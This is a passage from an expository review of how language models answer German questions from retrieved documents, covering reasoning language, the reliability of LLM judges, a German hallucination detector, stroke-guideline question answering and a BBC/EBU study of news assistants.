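On the single-passage questions, results were significantly better without reasoning than in each of the four reasoning settings. German and unconstrained reasoning were significantly better than French. Forced English scored 0.18 higher than French, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. German, forced English and unconstrained reasoning did not differ significantly from one another.

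The three settings may still differ. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.07 for the difference between two settings, so the true difference between German and unconstrained reasoning could plausibly be anything from 0.15 in favour of unconstrained reasoning to 0.12 in favour of German.

The ranking changed on the multi-hop questions, where answering without reasoning tied with reasoning in French for last place. Hauck and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only when a question requires several passages and mostly adds noise on simpler questions. All three reviewers rated unconstrained reasoning above no reasoning, but with 30 questions the difference of 0.23 could be due to chance.

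Written reasoning raised accuracy in XRAG, where every question requires two articles. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, found that reasoning lowered the scores of all six Qwen3 models tested on finding information in long texts, with Qwen3-30B-A3B falling from 91.6 to 86.6. They suspect that the reasoning interferes with a task that does not need it.

### A judge that prefers short answers

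The model's advantage without reasoning may come partly from how the judge rates longer answers. Answers rated 5 had 63 words on average, while poorly rated ones had up to 113. Hauck and colleagues suggest that a longer answer contains more details for the judge to mark down. The model wrote its shortest answers without reasoning, at 64 words on average, so this effect would have helped it most there. The link between length and rating could also arise because a model that has not found the answer writes more to make up for it.

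One of the researchers rated 50 answers by hand to check the judge. The two ratings were identical for 66% of the answers and within one point for 90%. In four of the five larger disagreements, the judge gave a 1 to an answer that the researcher rated 3 or 4. When asked which kind of dragon nests in certain coastal mountains, the model correctly named the "Westwinddrache" and quoted the supporting sentence, but the judge gave the answer a 1.

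On these 50 answers, the judge's ratings averaged 3.12 and the human's 3.32. This difference is about as large as the one between German and French reasoning. It wouldn't affect comparisons between settings if the judge were equally strict in all of them, but the five answers checked per setting are far too few to tell.

The preference for short answers does not explain why German reasoning did better than French. Answers after German reasoning were slightly longer than those after French reasoning, at 85 words against 82, so this preference would have put German at a disadvantage.

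### Does it help to match the language of the documents?

Hauck and colleagues argue that reasoning in German worked better than reasoning in French because German was the language of the question and the passages. They point out that the model was not trained to reason in either language and is better at French, so reasoning in French should have worked better if proficiency were decisive. The model's average benchmark score in the Qwen3 report is 71.8 in French and 68.2 in German.

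But those two averages cover different tests. The French one includes two tests that the German one lacks. Of the four tests in both, three are translations of the same questions, and there the two languages are about level:

| Test | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| MMMLU (general knowledge) | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| MT-AIME24 (competition maths) | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| PolyMath (maths) | 46.9 | 46.6 |
| INCLUDE (separate exam questions in each language) | 83.3 | 64.3 |

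The model scores clearly higher in French than in German only on INCLUDE. All the German scores on that test are multiples of 1/14, which suggests that it had just 14 German questions. The model is probably about equally good at the two languages.

These benchmarks show how well the model answers French and German questions, but it probably reasoned about both in English, as the Qwen3 models did for Zhao and colleagues, so the scores may not show how well it reasons in French or German. When Zhao and colleagues made the models reason in those languages, the larger Qwen3 model lost 13 points on French questions and 9 on German ones, while the smaller one lost 8 and 10. These results give no consistent sign that reasoning in French is worse than reasoning in German.

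The argument still holds in a weaker form. The model was not less proficient in German than in French, but if it is equally good at both, German's lead over French still needs an explanation. A plausible one is that German is also the language of the documents.

The results for English are harder to explain this way, because English does not match the German documents either, yet reasoning in English worked as well as reasoning in German. Hauck and colleagues attribute this to the model's English training, which would make up for the mismatch. That may be right, but a single set of German documents cannot show it. Repeating the experiment with French documents would be a good check. If matching the documents' language matters, reasoning in French should then work better than reasoning in German.

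Their second piece of evidence comes from the two ways of cutting the books:

| Reasoning | Fixed-length passages | Section-based passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.409 | 3.701 | 0.29 |
| English | 3.467 | 3.670 | 0.20 |
| Unconstrained | 3.636 | 3.718 | 0.08 |

Sections and their headings helped most when the reasoning was in German. Hauck and colleagues take this as a sign that a model makes better use of German structure when it reasons in German. The gain was statistically significant for German reasoning but not for unconstrained reasoning. However, the gain for German was only 0.09 larger than the gain for forced English, a difference that chance could easily produce.

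Many RAG systems cut their documents into fixed-length passages. With these passages, forcing the model to reason in German lowered the average rating by 0.23 compared with letting it reason freely. This difference is unlikely to be chance if the standard error is similar to that for the section-based passages. Operators of such systems may therefore get worse answers if they force German reasoning.

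The multi-hop questions add little evidence. German again scored higher than French, by 0.11. Hauck and colleagues count this in favour of their argument because people rated the answers, but the whole difference comes from one of the three reviewers, since the other two gave German and French the same average.

All of these results come from one model. Other models have had different amounts of German in their reasoning examples, so the settings could easily rank in a different order for them.

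### A lost umlaut and searches in French

Hauck and colleagues also noticed two kinds of failure when the model did not reason in German.

After reasoning in English, the model misspelled the name of Südask, a river in the game, as "Sudask" in its German answer. It spelled the name correctly after reasoning in German. The model had probably dropped the umlaut in its English notes, as English writers often do, and then copied that spelling instead of the one in the passage.

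A German reader would still recognise the river without the umlaut in its name, but an umlaut can distinguish two words, such as "drucken" (to print) and "drücken" (to press). In a system with keyword retrieval, a misspelled name could also make the next search fail, because "Sudask" doesn't match "Südask" unless the index treats *u* and *ü* as the same letter.

The other failure affects the search directly. When forced to reason in French, the model sometimes wrote its search queries in French too, although all the documents were in German. The language of its reasoning can carry over into the queries because the model writes them itself. This could not happen in a simple RAG system, where the retriever receives the user's own question.

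This offers another explanation for the low French score. Perhaps French reasoning did not make the model worse at using German passages but kept it from finding them. Suppose a failed search leaves the model where it was with no search at all, at a rating of about 1.3 instead of 3.7. The share of questions with failed searches that would account for the entire difference between German and French is then

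0.21 / (3.70 − 1.34) = 0.09

or 9%. The share of questions with French queries would have to be higher, because the embedding model is multilingual and would often find the right German passage anyway, and the model can search again. Hauck and colleagues did not count the French queries or publish hit rates, so nobody can tell how much of the difference arose in the search. For an operator, this matters more than the theory behind it, since query language is easy to check in a log and to correct with a translation step.

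Choosing a search language is also difficult for systems that search in many languages, because the right language can change from one step of a search to the next. In *CocoonBench* (2026), search agents that were given a starting language, taken from one part of the evidence, were slightly more accurate on average. But they also followed leads in the wrong language far more often, at 34.3% compared with 16.7% and 14.4% under the other prompts.

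### Forced German without documents

Earlier studies found a clearer disadvantage. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open models maths and science questions in 11 languages, without any documents. They introduced the method of writing the opening of the reasoning trace, which Hauck and colleagues later adopted. Three of Qi and Chen's team also ran the test with a single passage in different languages.

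On competition maths, the opening raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, but the model's accuracy, averaged over all the languages, fell from 26% to 17%. On much easier school maths, the same model's accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

Zhao and colleagues give figures for German, based on translated multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The table compares asking a model to reason in German with giving it a German opening sentence.

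| Model | Accuracy, request only (%) | Reasoning in German (%) | Accuracy, German opening (%) | Reasoning in German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 1 | 64 | 89 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 | 67 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 66 | 17 | 60 | 94 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 70 | 87 | 71 | 97 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 78 | 5 | 76 | 81 |

The two Qwen3 models lost 10 and 9 points when they had to reason in German instead of English. The 32B DeepSeek model, which already reasoned mostly in German when asked, lost no points.

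Part of the loss comes from forcing the opening rather than from the language. Qwen3 14B already reasoned in English on English questions, yet an English opening lowered its accuracy on them from 77% to 71%. Mofakhami and colleagues explain that an opening the model would not have chosen can push it away from the reasoning it does best. For Qwen3 32B, the English opening lowered accuracy by only 1 point, so forcing the language of its reasoning widened its language gap from 5 points to 13.

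Forcing the model to reason in German lowered its score only slightly in the Dark Eye test with section-based passages. Matching the language of the documents may have helped, as Hauck and colleagues believe. But most of their questions required little reasoning, and the model did best on those with none, so the language of its reasoning can hardly have mattered much. Qi and colleagues likewise found that the language of reasoning mattered less in school maths than in competition maths. The multi-hop questions would be a better test. On those, forced German scored 0.12 below unconstrained reasoning, a difference too small to interpret with 30 questions.

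Both teams suspect that training a model to reason in a given language would work better than forcing it to, but a little training is not enough. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on 100 examples each in Japanese, Thai and Telugu, it reasoned in those languages much more often, but its accuracy fell.

Mofakhami and colleagues had more success by mixing reasoning examples in 45 languages, including German, into the training of a small open model from the start. The model reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time on each of six tests. On five of them, it was at most 2% to 3% less accurate outside English than a matching model trained to reason in English. On the sixth, advanced maths, it scored 11.1%, compared with 18.6% for the matching model. None of the tests involved retrieved documents, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would answer better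 from German passages than one that reasons in English.

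## Questions written by German speakers, and who grades the answers

Most of the tests so far used translated questions, had a language model grade the answers, or both. In *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of each language wrote the questions and graded the answers sentence by sentence. They found that the retrieved passages supported 71.2% of the German sentences and 65.2% of the English ones, a language gap of −6 points.

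This doesn't show that language models are more faithful in German, because the questions differ between the languages, chance could explain the difference, and the two groups of graders seem to have applied the guidelines differently. The human grades are more useful for checking how well LLM judges grade, since many of the other results depend on them.

### How the native speakers graded

The questions come from MIRACL, the collection of Wikipedia questions that NoMIRACL also draws on. Cruz Blandón and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time, such as a person's age. For each remaining question, they used BM25 to choose five passages, and if none was relevant, they swapped in one that was. Because every question had at least one useful passage, the test doesn't measure how well the search works or whether models abstain when no passage helps.

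Two closed models (Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini) and three open ones (Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) wrote the answers. Each model answered 50 of the 250 questions in each language, and no two models answered the same question.

The graders decided whether the passages supported each sentence and chose a more detailed label to explain why. They also marked whether the sentence was relevant to the question. In early trials they agreed so poorly that the team drew up a flow chart for them.

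| Grade | English sentences (%) | German sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Direct paraphrase | 8.5 | 41.7 |
| Logical conclusion | 41.2 | 28.2 |
| Other | 15.5 | 1.3 |
| **Not supported** | 31.5 | 26.7 |
| Adds new information | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Contradicts the passages | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| Mixes up references | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Shifts the nuance | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Faulty reasoning | 10.0 | 0.6 |
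| Opinion as fact, or other | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| **Hard to determine** | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| **Irrelevant to the question** (graded separately) | 2.2 | 12.2 |

### Why the German lead proves little

If the 400 English and 468 German sentences were all independent, the standard error of the gap would be 3.2 points and the 95% interval would run from −12.2 to 0.2, which already includes zero. But sentences from the same answer are not independent. If they were always right or wrong together, each language would have only 250 independent observations, and the interval would widen to −14.1 to 2.1.

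The questions may also have been easier in German. English and German speakers asked about different things, and the passages came from different Wikipedias. The graders labelled 41.7% of the German sentences as direct paraphrases, but 8.5% of the English ones. Perhaps the English questions more often required drawing a conclusion, which is easier to get wrong than restating a single fact.

Another possibility is that the graders used the labels differently. On the ten answers per language that three people graded, they agreed well on whether a sentence was supported (0.93 in English and 0.84 in German, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the detailed labels, agreement fell to 0.63 and 0.47. Graders labeled 10.0% of the English sentences as faulty reasoning, but less than 2% in each of the other four languages tested. Models usually reason best in English, so the English graders may have chosen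 this label more readily.

One published German example raises similar doubts about the contradictions. When asked for a well-known university in Pennsylvania, a model began with "Hier sind einige Beispiele:" (here are some examples). The grader marked this phrase as both a contradiction and irrelevant, although it makes no claim that could contradict anything. If the graders treated other introductory phrases this way, the German figures of 11.3% for contradictions and 12.2% for irrelevant sentences are too high.

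The German lead also depends on which faults count. New information, contradictions and mixed-up references together affect 23.9% of the German sentences and 13.0% of the English ones. English has more unsupported sentences overall only because of faulty reasoning and shifts in nuance, which take the most judgement to identify.

Three of the five models had a higher share of supported sentences in German, and the other two in English. One model produced most of the irrelevant German sentences. The graders found 25.5% of its German sentences irrelevant but none of its English ones, while no other model exceeded 7.3% in German. The team did not name the models, so these results can't be used to compare open and closed ones.

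### How well language models grade

Cruz Blandón and colleagues also had four language models judge whether the passages supported each sentence and compared their verdicts with the human ones. They left out the sentences that people had found hard to determine. Their measure is balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported sentences the judge accepts + share of unsupported sentences it rejects)

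Ordinary accuracy would make a lenient judge look good. A judge that accepted every German sentence would be right 72.7% of the time, because 72.7% of the sentences are supported, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

The basic prompt asked only whether the passages supported the sentence. A longer prompt added criteria from the human guidelines, for example that a sentence is unsupported if it changes the level of certainty. A third prompt also asked for written reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

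| Judge | Type | English, basic | English, guidelines | English, guidelines and reasoning | German, basic | German, guidelines | German, guidelines and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 59.8 | 70.0 | 68.4 | 61.1 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | open | 60.1 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | open | 58.0 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | open | 51.0 | 53.0 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 60.0 |

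The guidelines raised the average from 57.2% to 62.7% in English and from 61.5% to 68.9% in German. GPT-4o mini gained more than 10 points in both languages, but even with guidelines, no judge came close to matching the human verdicts. Without guidelines, a judge has no set definition of "supported" to apply, so adding them is an easy improvement for anyone who grades answers this way.

The judges did better in German than in English in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but this may only be because the German sentences were easier to grade. The judges made most of their mistakes on faulty reasoning, shifts of nuance and logical conclusions. Faulty reasoning and shifts of nuance make up more than half of the unsupported sentences in English but less than 5% in German.

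Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. The team published a breakdown for French, based on the prompt with guidelines and reasoning. GPT-4o mini accepted 87.2% of the supported sentences but rejected only 60.3% of the unsupported ones. Llama 3.2 90B accepted 92.5% and rejected 33.8%, so it missed about two thirds of the unsupported sentences.

### How a judge can hide a language gap

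Suppose a system's answers are truly supported 80% of the time in English and 70% of the time in German, a gap of 10 points. The judge accepts 90% of the supported sentences in both languages. It also wrongly accepts 30% of the unsupported sentences in English and 50% in German. The share of sentences it reports as supported is then

English: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78

German: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.78

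The real gap of 10 points does not appear in these scores, so an operator who saw only them would conclude that the system serves both groups of users equally well.

If people have graded some of the same sentences, the operator can correct for this. Let r be the share of supported sentences the judge accepts and m the share of unsupported ones it misses. The true share is then

(reported share − m) / (r − m)

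For German, this gives (0.78 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.70, as it should. But the correction needs a good estimate of m. If people graded 100 German sentences and found 30 unsupported, the estimate of m would have a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.68. The true German share could then be anywhere from about 46% to 79%, even if r were known exactly.

A judge can also show a gap between English and German where none exists, even if its balanced accuracy is the same in both languages. Suppose 80% of the sentences are supported in each language. In English the judge accepts 90% of the supported sentences and 30% of the unsupported ones, and in German it accepts 70% and 10%. Its balanced accuracy is 80% in both, but it accepts 78% of all the English sentences and only 58% of the German ones. Operators should therefore check, separately in each language, how often the judge rejects supported sentences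 and how often it accepts unsupported ones.

Nobody can apply this correction to the German results of the Munich advice system or XRAG, because neither team had people check the judges' German grades. Hauck and colleagues checked theirs, but only on 50 answers.

### Judges that do worse in German

Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite pattern with MEMERAG's human grades. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, they trained small open models to grade without human labels. A model first summarises an article faithfully. It then writes a version of the article full of contradictory statements and summarises that too. The second summary doesn't match the original article, so it provides examples of unfaithful sentences. The model grades sentences from both summaries and explains its verdicts. The team keeps the verdicts that match the expected label,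 trains the model on them and repeats the process.

The table shows balanced accuracy on MEMERAG, in percent, for two of these self-taught judges and four others. MiniCheck is a specialised judge trained only on English.

| Judge | English | German | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 | 57.9 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, self-taught | 77.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.3 | 67.9 | 8.4 |
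| Gemma 2 9B, self-taught | 78.4 | 70.6 | 7.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.1 | 71.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.6 | 76.1 | 3.5 |

All six judges did worse in German. The two studies have no judge in common, so it is hard to say why they disagree. The closest pair is Qwen2.5 72B here and Qwen2.5 32B with guidelines and reasoning in the earlier study. They scored about the same in German (76.1% and 76.8%), but the 72B model scored 17 points higher in English (79.6% against 62.5%), so most of the disagreement seems to come from the English grades. The prompt is one possible cause, since Alfano and colleagues listed eight kinds of error for the judge to look for. Neither study supports a general rule about whether judges are better or worse in German.

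The two self-taught judges in the table were trained only on English articles, yet they also improved in German, with Qwen2.5 7B gaining 11.6 points. Across all the test languages, training on English alone raised balanced accuracy by 7.8 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for training on a mixture of languages. A firm may therefore be able to improve a German judge without German training data, although it would still need people to grade German answers to check the result.

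Another option is to translate everything into English before grading, which Alfano and colleagues tried with four models. In German, balanced accuracy fell by 1.6 points for Mistral Nemo, 2.5 for Qwen2.5 3B and 2.6 for Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 0.3 for Qwen2.5 7B. Chance could explain any one of these small changes, but they give no reason to expect a benefit. Translation did help all four models in Hindi, which they know less well.

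Translation can also remove the error the judge is supposed to find. If a handbook says employees "sollen" (should) report an absence by nine and the answer says they "müssen" (must), the answer has changed the meaning. If the translator writes "are required to" for both, the answer looks faithful.

### The language of the grading prompt

A firm might instead translate the grading instructions into German and leave the answers as they are. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) shows that this can change the grades considerably, raising them with some judges and lowering them with others. The study tested four open judges with nine kinds of prompt in 27 languages, including German. Most of the graded texts were human-written reference answers, summaries and translations, which should receive high grades in any language.

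Writing the grading instructions in the language of the text instead of English raised the average grade Gemma 3 27B gave by 0.83 points on a 1-to-5 scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse 32B gave by 0.32. The published breakdown by language omits German, but the change for Gemma and Qwen2.5 32B was +1.24 and −0.68 respectively in French, and +1.84 and −0.91 in Spanish. Gemma's increase is partly due to the unusually low grades it gave with the basic English prompt. A team that graded English answers with English instructions and German answers with German ones could easily mistake a shift of this size for a difference in answer quality between the two languages.

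The choice of judge affected grades more than the choice of prompt. Judges accounted for 8.7% of the variation in grades and prompts for 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from particular prompts suiting particular judges, so a prompt that works well with one judge may not work well with another.

The results are more reassuring for German than for languages with little training text. Average grades differed by only 0.13 for translations and 0.41 for summaries among English, French, German and Spanish, but by 1.60 for translations into the languages with the least training text. But the German texts were all good, so the results show only that the judges don't mark down good German text much more than good English text, not whether they catch errors equally often in both languages.

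Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges with human graders, though not in German. Even the highest average correlation with human grades was rather low, at 0.48, when the prompt told the judge to act as an expert evaluator for the task and language. The lowest was 0.32, when the prompt called for translating the text into English before grading.

They also cite an earlier test by Fu and Liu, in which five judges graded the same content in 25 languages. The verdicts agreed only weakly across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3, and neither larger models nor multilingual training made them more consistent.

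### A small German detector

A large judge model may be too slow or expensive for a firm that wants to check every answer as its system produces it. Verdha (2025), in *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG Applications*, trained a much smaller model to mark unsupported passages in German answers. It has 610 million parameters, so a firm can run it on its own machines.

The training data is a translation of RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 English answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts. Translation changes the word order, so a marked phrase may end up elsewhere in the sentence. Verdha put tags around the marked phrases and told the translating model, Gemma 3 27B, to keep the tags.

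The table shows how well the detector recognises answers that contain at least one unsupported passage. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty answers that the detector flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Detector | Language | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | F1, question answering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
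| German detector, 610M | German | 77.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt | German | 44.5 | 95.0 | 60.6 | 40.2 |
| LettuceDetect, large | English | 80.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 70.2 |

GPT-4.1 mini missed few faulty answers, but more than half of the answers it flagged were fine. The German detector was more balanced and came within about 4 points of LettuceDetect, the English detector Verdha modelled it on. On question answering, the task most like a company's RAG system, the difference was 5.5 points, and about 42% of the German detector's warnings were false alarms. The two detectors use different base models, so the difference may not be due to language alone.

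All the German test answers were translations as well. Verdha checked 300 of them by hand and found most good, except for the 100 based on structured data about businesses, where the translator had left many labels in English. After she corrected these, the detector's F1 on the sample fell from 79.6 to 71.8. The detector had presumably learned the same mistakes from its training data. Its other scores may likewise overstate how well it works on answers that a model writes directly in German.

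### A ranking by one judge

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2024), by Thakur, who also led the NoMIRACL study, Kazi and colleagues, used a judge to rank models rather than to grade single answers. Its questions also come from MIRACL, and 304 are in German. Nineteen models answered from passages that people had already marked as relevant or irrelevant. GPT-4o compared the models' answers in pairs on a sample of up to 100 questions per language and chose the better answer in each pair.

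A Bradley–Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for each model. If two models have scores a and b, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The table shows eight of the 19 models.

| Model | Type | German score | German rank | English score | English rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 2.64 | 1 | 2.31 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | closed | 2.50 | 2 | 2.24 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 1.00 | 3 | 0.69 | 4 |
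| Llama 3 70B | open | 0.92 | 4 | 1.08 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | open | 0.48 | 5 | 0.12 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | −0.08 | 10 | −0.31 | 13 |
| Qwen2 7B | open | −0.33 | 14 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | open | −1.79 | 19 | −0.76 | 16 |

In German, GPT-4o would beat Mixtral 8x22B, the best open model, in about 84% of comparisons. The scores in each language average zero, so they only show how a model compares with the other 18 in that language. They would not change if every model were equally worse in German, so GPT-4o's higher score in German doesn't mean that it answers better in German than in English.

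The ranking can still show which models do relatively worse in German. Qwen2 7B fell from fifth place in English to fourteenth in German, and its 95% intervals in the two languages don't overlap. An operator who picked a small model based on its English results could choose badly for German users. Most other changes in the middle of the table mean little, because many of these models have nearly the same score.

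All three closed models are from OpenAI, and so is the judge, GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour models from its own family. Such a bias can't explain the whole ranking, since GPT-3.5 came behind seven open models in German, but it could have widened the lead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The team could not afford to repeat the comparisons with a judge from another company. Comparing all 19 models on a single question takes 171 verdicts and costs 5 to 10 dollars.

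Many other studies also rely on a single judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work or for languages with little available text, including MEMERAG and MIRAGE-Bench. Only one of the 33 combined the verdicts of several judges, as XRAG does. The survey found that researchers tend to trust LLM judges too much outside English.

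To save money, Thakur and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict GPT-4o's ranking of the language models from cheaper measurements, such as whether an answer cites the relevant passages. The predicted ranking matched GPT-4o's less closely in German than in any of the other 17 languages, although it still put about 91% of the pairs of models in the same order. Because the statistical model was trained on GPT-4o's judgments, it would also reproduce any bias GPT-4o has in German.

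## Systems that answer German users on medicine and news

Doctors and journalists, rather than a language model, graded the answers in two tests that come close to real use. The best of four systems in Düsseldorf correctly answered 71% of questions about German medical guidelines. In an international study of news, 45% of the answers from commercial assistants had at least one serious fault.

Neither test measures the gap in reliability between English and German. The medical test has no English questions, and the report on the news study gives no separate results for German.

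### Questions about German stroke guidelines

In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system on two German guidelines for doctors. One covers narrowed carotid arteries, which carry blood through the neck to the brain, and the other covers acute treatment of strokes caused by a blocked vessel.

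Two of the doctors on the team wrote 85 questions in German. For each question, an OpenAI embedding model selected the best five of 770 passages. Two closed and two open models then answered from those passages. GPT-4o mini also answered all the questions without passages.

A neuroradiologist and a neurologist, both native German speakers, graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. They counted an answer as inaccurate if it was incomplete or slightly wrong but would not lead to a harmful decision. They counted it as wrong if it did not address the question, got the facts wrong or could endanger a patient.

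| Model | Type | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 60 (70.6%) | 16 (18.8%) | 9 (10.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 55 (64.7%) | 17 (20.0%) | 13 (15.3%) |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 49 (57.6%) | 23 (27.1%) | 13 (15.3%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 48 (56.6%) | 22 (25.9%) | 15 (17.6%) |
| GPT-4o mini, no passages | closed | 17 (20.0%) | 40 (47.1%) | 28 (32.9%) |

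GPT-4o mini answered nearly three times as many questions correctly with the passages as without them. That effect is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the four models that had passages could be due to chance.

### Five questions between Claude and Llama

Claude, the best closed model, answered five more questions correctly than Llama, the best open one, a difference of 5.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated with the standard error for separate sets of questions, runs from −8.2 to 19.9 points. The test would need about 480 questions for the interval around a difference of this size to exclude zero.

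A paired calculation can't settle the matter either. Even if the two models differed on only five questions and Claude got all five right, a split this uneven would occur by chance one time in 16, more often than the usual limit of one in 20. If they differed on more questions, the evidence for Claude would be weaker.

Closed and open models also alternate in the ranking. The two closed models together gave 109 correct answers out of 170, and the two open ones gave 103. Claude's lead of 12 questions over Mixtral comes closest to significance. By the same paired calculation, it would be significant if the two models had different outcomes on at most 30 of the 85 questions. But it is the largest of the six pairwise differences between the four models, and the largest of six will often look large by chance.

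Vach and colleagues see Llama's result as promising for hospitals, which could run an open model on their own machines and keep patient data on site. Their own system ran Llama through a cloud provider and sent every question to OpenAI for the search, so a hospital would also have to replace OpenAI's embedding model. This probably wouldn't make the search worse, because BM25 (82.0%) and the open model BGE-M3 (78.4%) both had higher hit rates than OpenAI's model (74.7%) on a separate set of generated questions.

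### Where the wrong answers came from

The four models that received passages gave 50 wrong answers in total. One researcher reviewed these and attributed 40 to retrieval, 8 to the model's reasoning and 2 to vague questions.

In some of the retrieval failures, the system confused surgery to clear the carotid artery with stenting, which holds the artery open with a small mesh tube. In others, a table had become unreadable when the program extracted it from the PDF, or the answer was scattered over several passages. In one reasoning failure, a model misread the age limit for an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve pressure on the brain. Claude was the only model without a reasoning failure.

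The resulting 80% figure for retrieval covers only 50 of the 128 flawed answers, because nobody classified the causes of the 78 inaccurate ones. The 40 retrieval failures are also not 40 separate bad searches, since all four models presumably received the same five passages for a given question and one bad search could produce four wrong answers. Llama and Mixtral each had 11 such failures, and as few as 11 questions may have caused all 40.

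Even so, better retrieval looks more valuable than a better model. If it turned all these failures into correct answers, Llama would gain 11 (from 55 to 66) and Claude eight (from 60 to 68), whereas switching from Llama to Claude gains five.

The grading scale has no category for abstention. If a system responds that the passages do not contain the answer, that would presumably count as wrong because it fails to address the question. Such a response is much safer for a doctor than an invented age limit, so the share of wrong answers does not measure how many answers are dangerous.

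The published passage length is also doubtful, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the system. Vach and colleagues give a maximum of 1,024 characters, but they also say the five passages total about 4,000 tokens. Five passages of that length would come to well under 2,000 tokens in German, so the limit was probably 1,024 tokens.

### No English version to compare with

Vach and colleagues conclude that the models understand German medical texts well despite being trained mainly on English. The small number of reasoning failures supports this. But the team did not test an English version of the guidelines and questions, so it is unknown whether the same system would have done better in English.

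*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes an English system that answers questions from the guidelines of NICE, the British body that advises on treatments. Its scores can't replace the missing comparison between English and German because the guidelines and questions are different. A proper test would need English translations of the German guidelines and the 85 questions, and doctors who can grade answers in both languages.

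The Düsseldorf questions are still valuable as a native test because German doctors wrote them about German documents. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that no large native German benchmark of clinical knowledge with expert reference answers is available yet. Researchers have instead tested German medical models on machine translations of English exams. The same paper cites a study in which medical models' performance fell by 39% when they had to write answers instead of choosing from a list. This is a good reason not to compare the Düsseldorf results with scores on English multiple-choice exams.

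All four models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. *HealMed* (2026) asks models medical questions with equivalent instructions in English, German and other languages, but gives them no documents, so it tests what a model has learned rather than how well it uses a guideline. The Dark Eye experiment used German documents and a newer open model, but no closed model for comparison.

Newer models would probably misread fewer passages, but misreading caused only 8 of the 50 wrong answers in Düsseldorf, and a better generator can't use a passage that the search did not find.

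### Journalists grade four news assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested assistants that millions of people use. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. All four are closed services that can search the web before they answer, so they work as RAG systems that use the web as their document collection.

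Every broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", in one of 14 languages. Some added questions about local news. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to the added ones, without knowing which assistant had written them.

The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinions, and missing context. A problem was significant if it could materially mislead the reader or had a similarly serious effect. Accuracy is close to correctness and sourcing is close to faithfulness, but an answer without any links also counts as having a significant sourcing problem.

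The table shows what share of answers to the core questions had significant problems. The shares for accuracy and context are calculated from the counts the EBU published for each assistant.

| Assistant | Any problem (%) | Sourcing (%) | Accuracy (%) | Context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
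| All four | 45 | 31 | 17 | 14 |

(The EBU's headline figure for accuracy is 20% because it includes misquotations.)

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant problem but the fewest with a significant factual error. Most of its problems were missing or useless sources. Without Gemini, about 34% of all answers would have a significant problem, instead of 45%. The accuracy column is the relevant one for readers who only want to know whether an answer is true, and the assistants are much closer together there.

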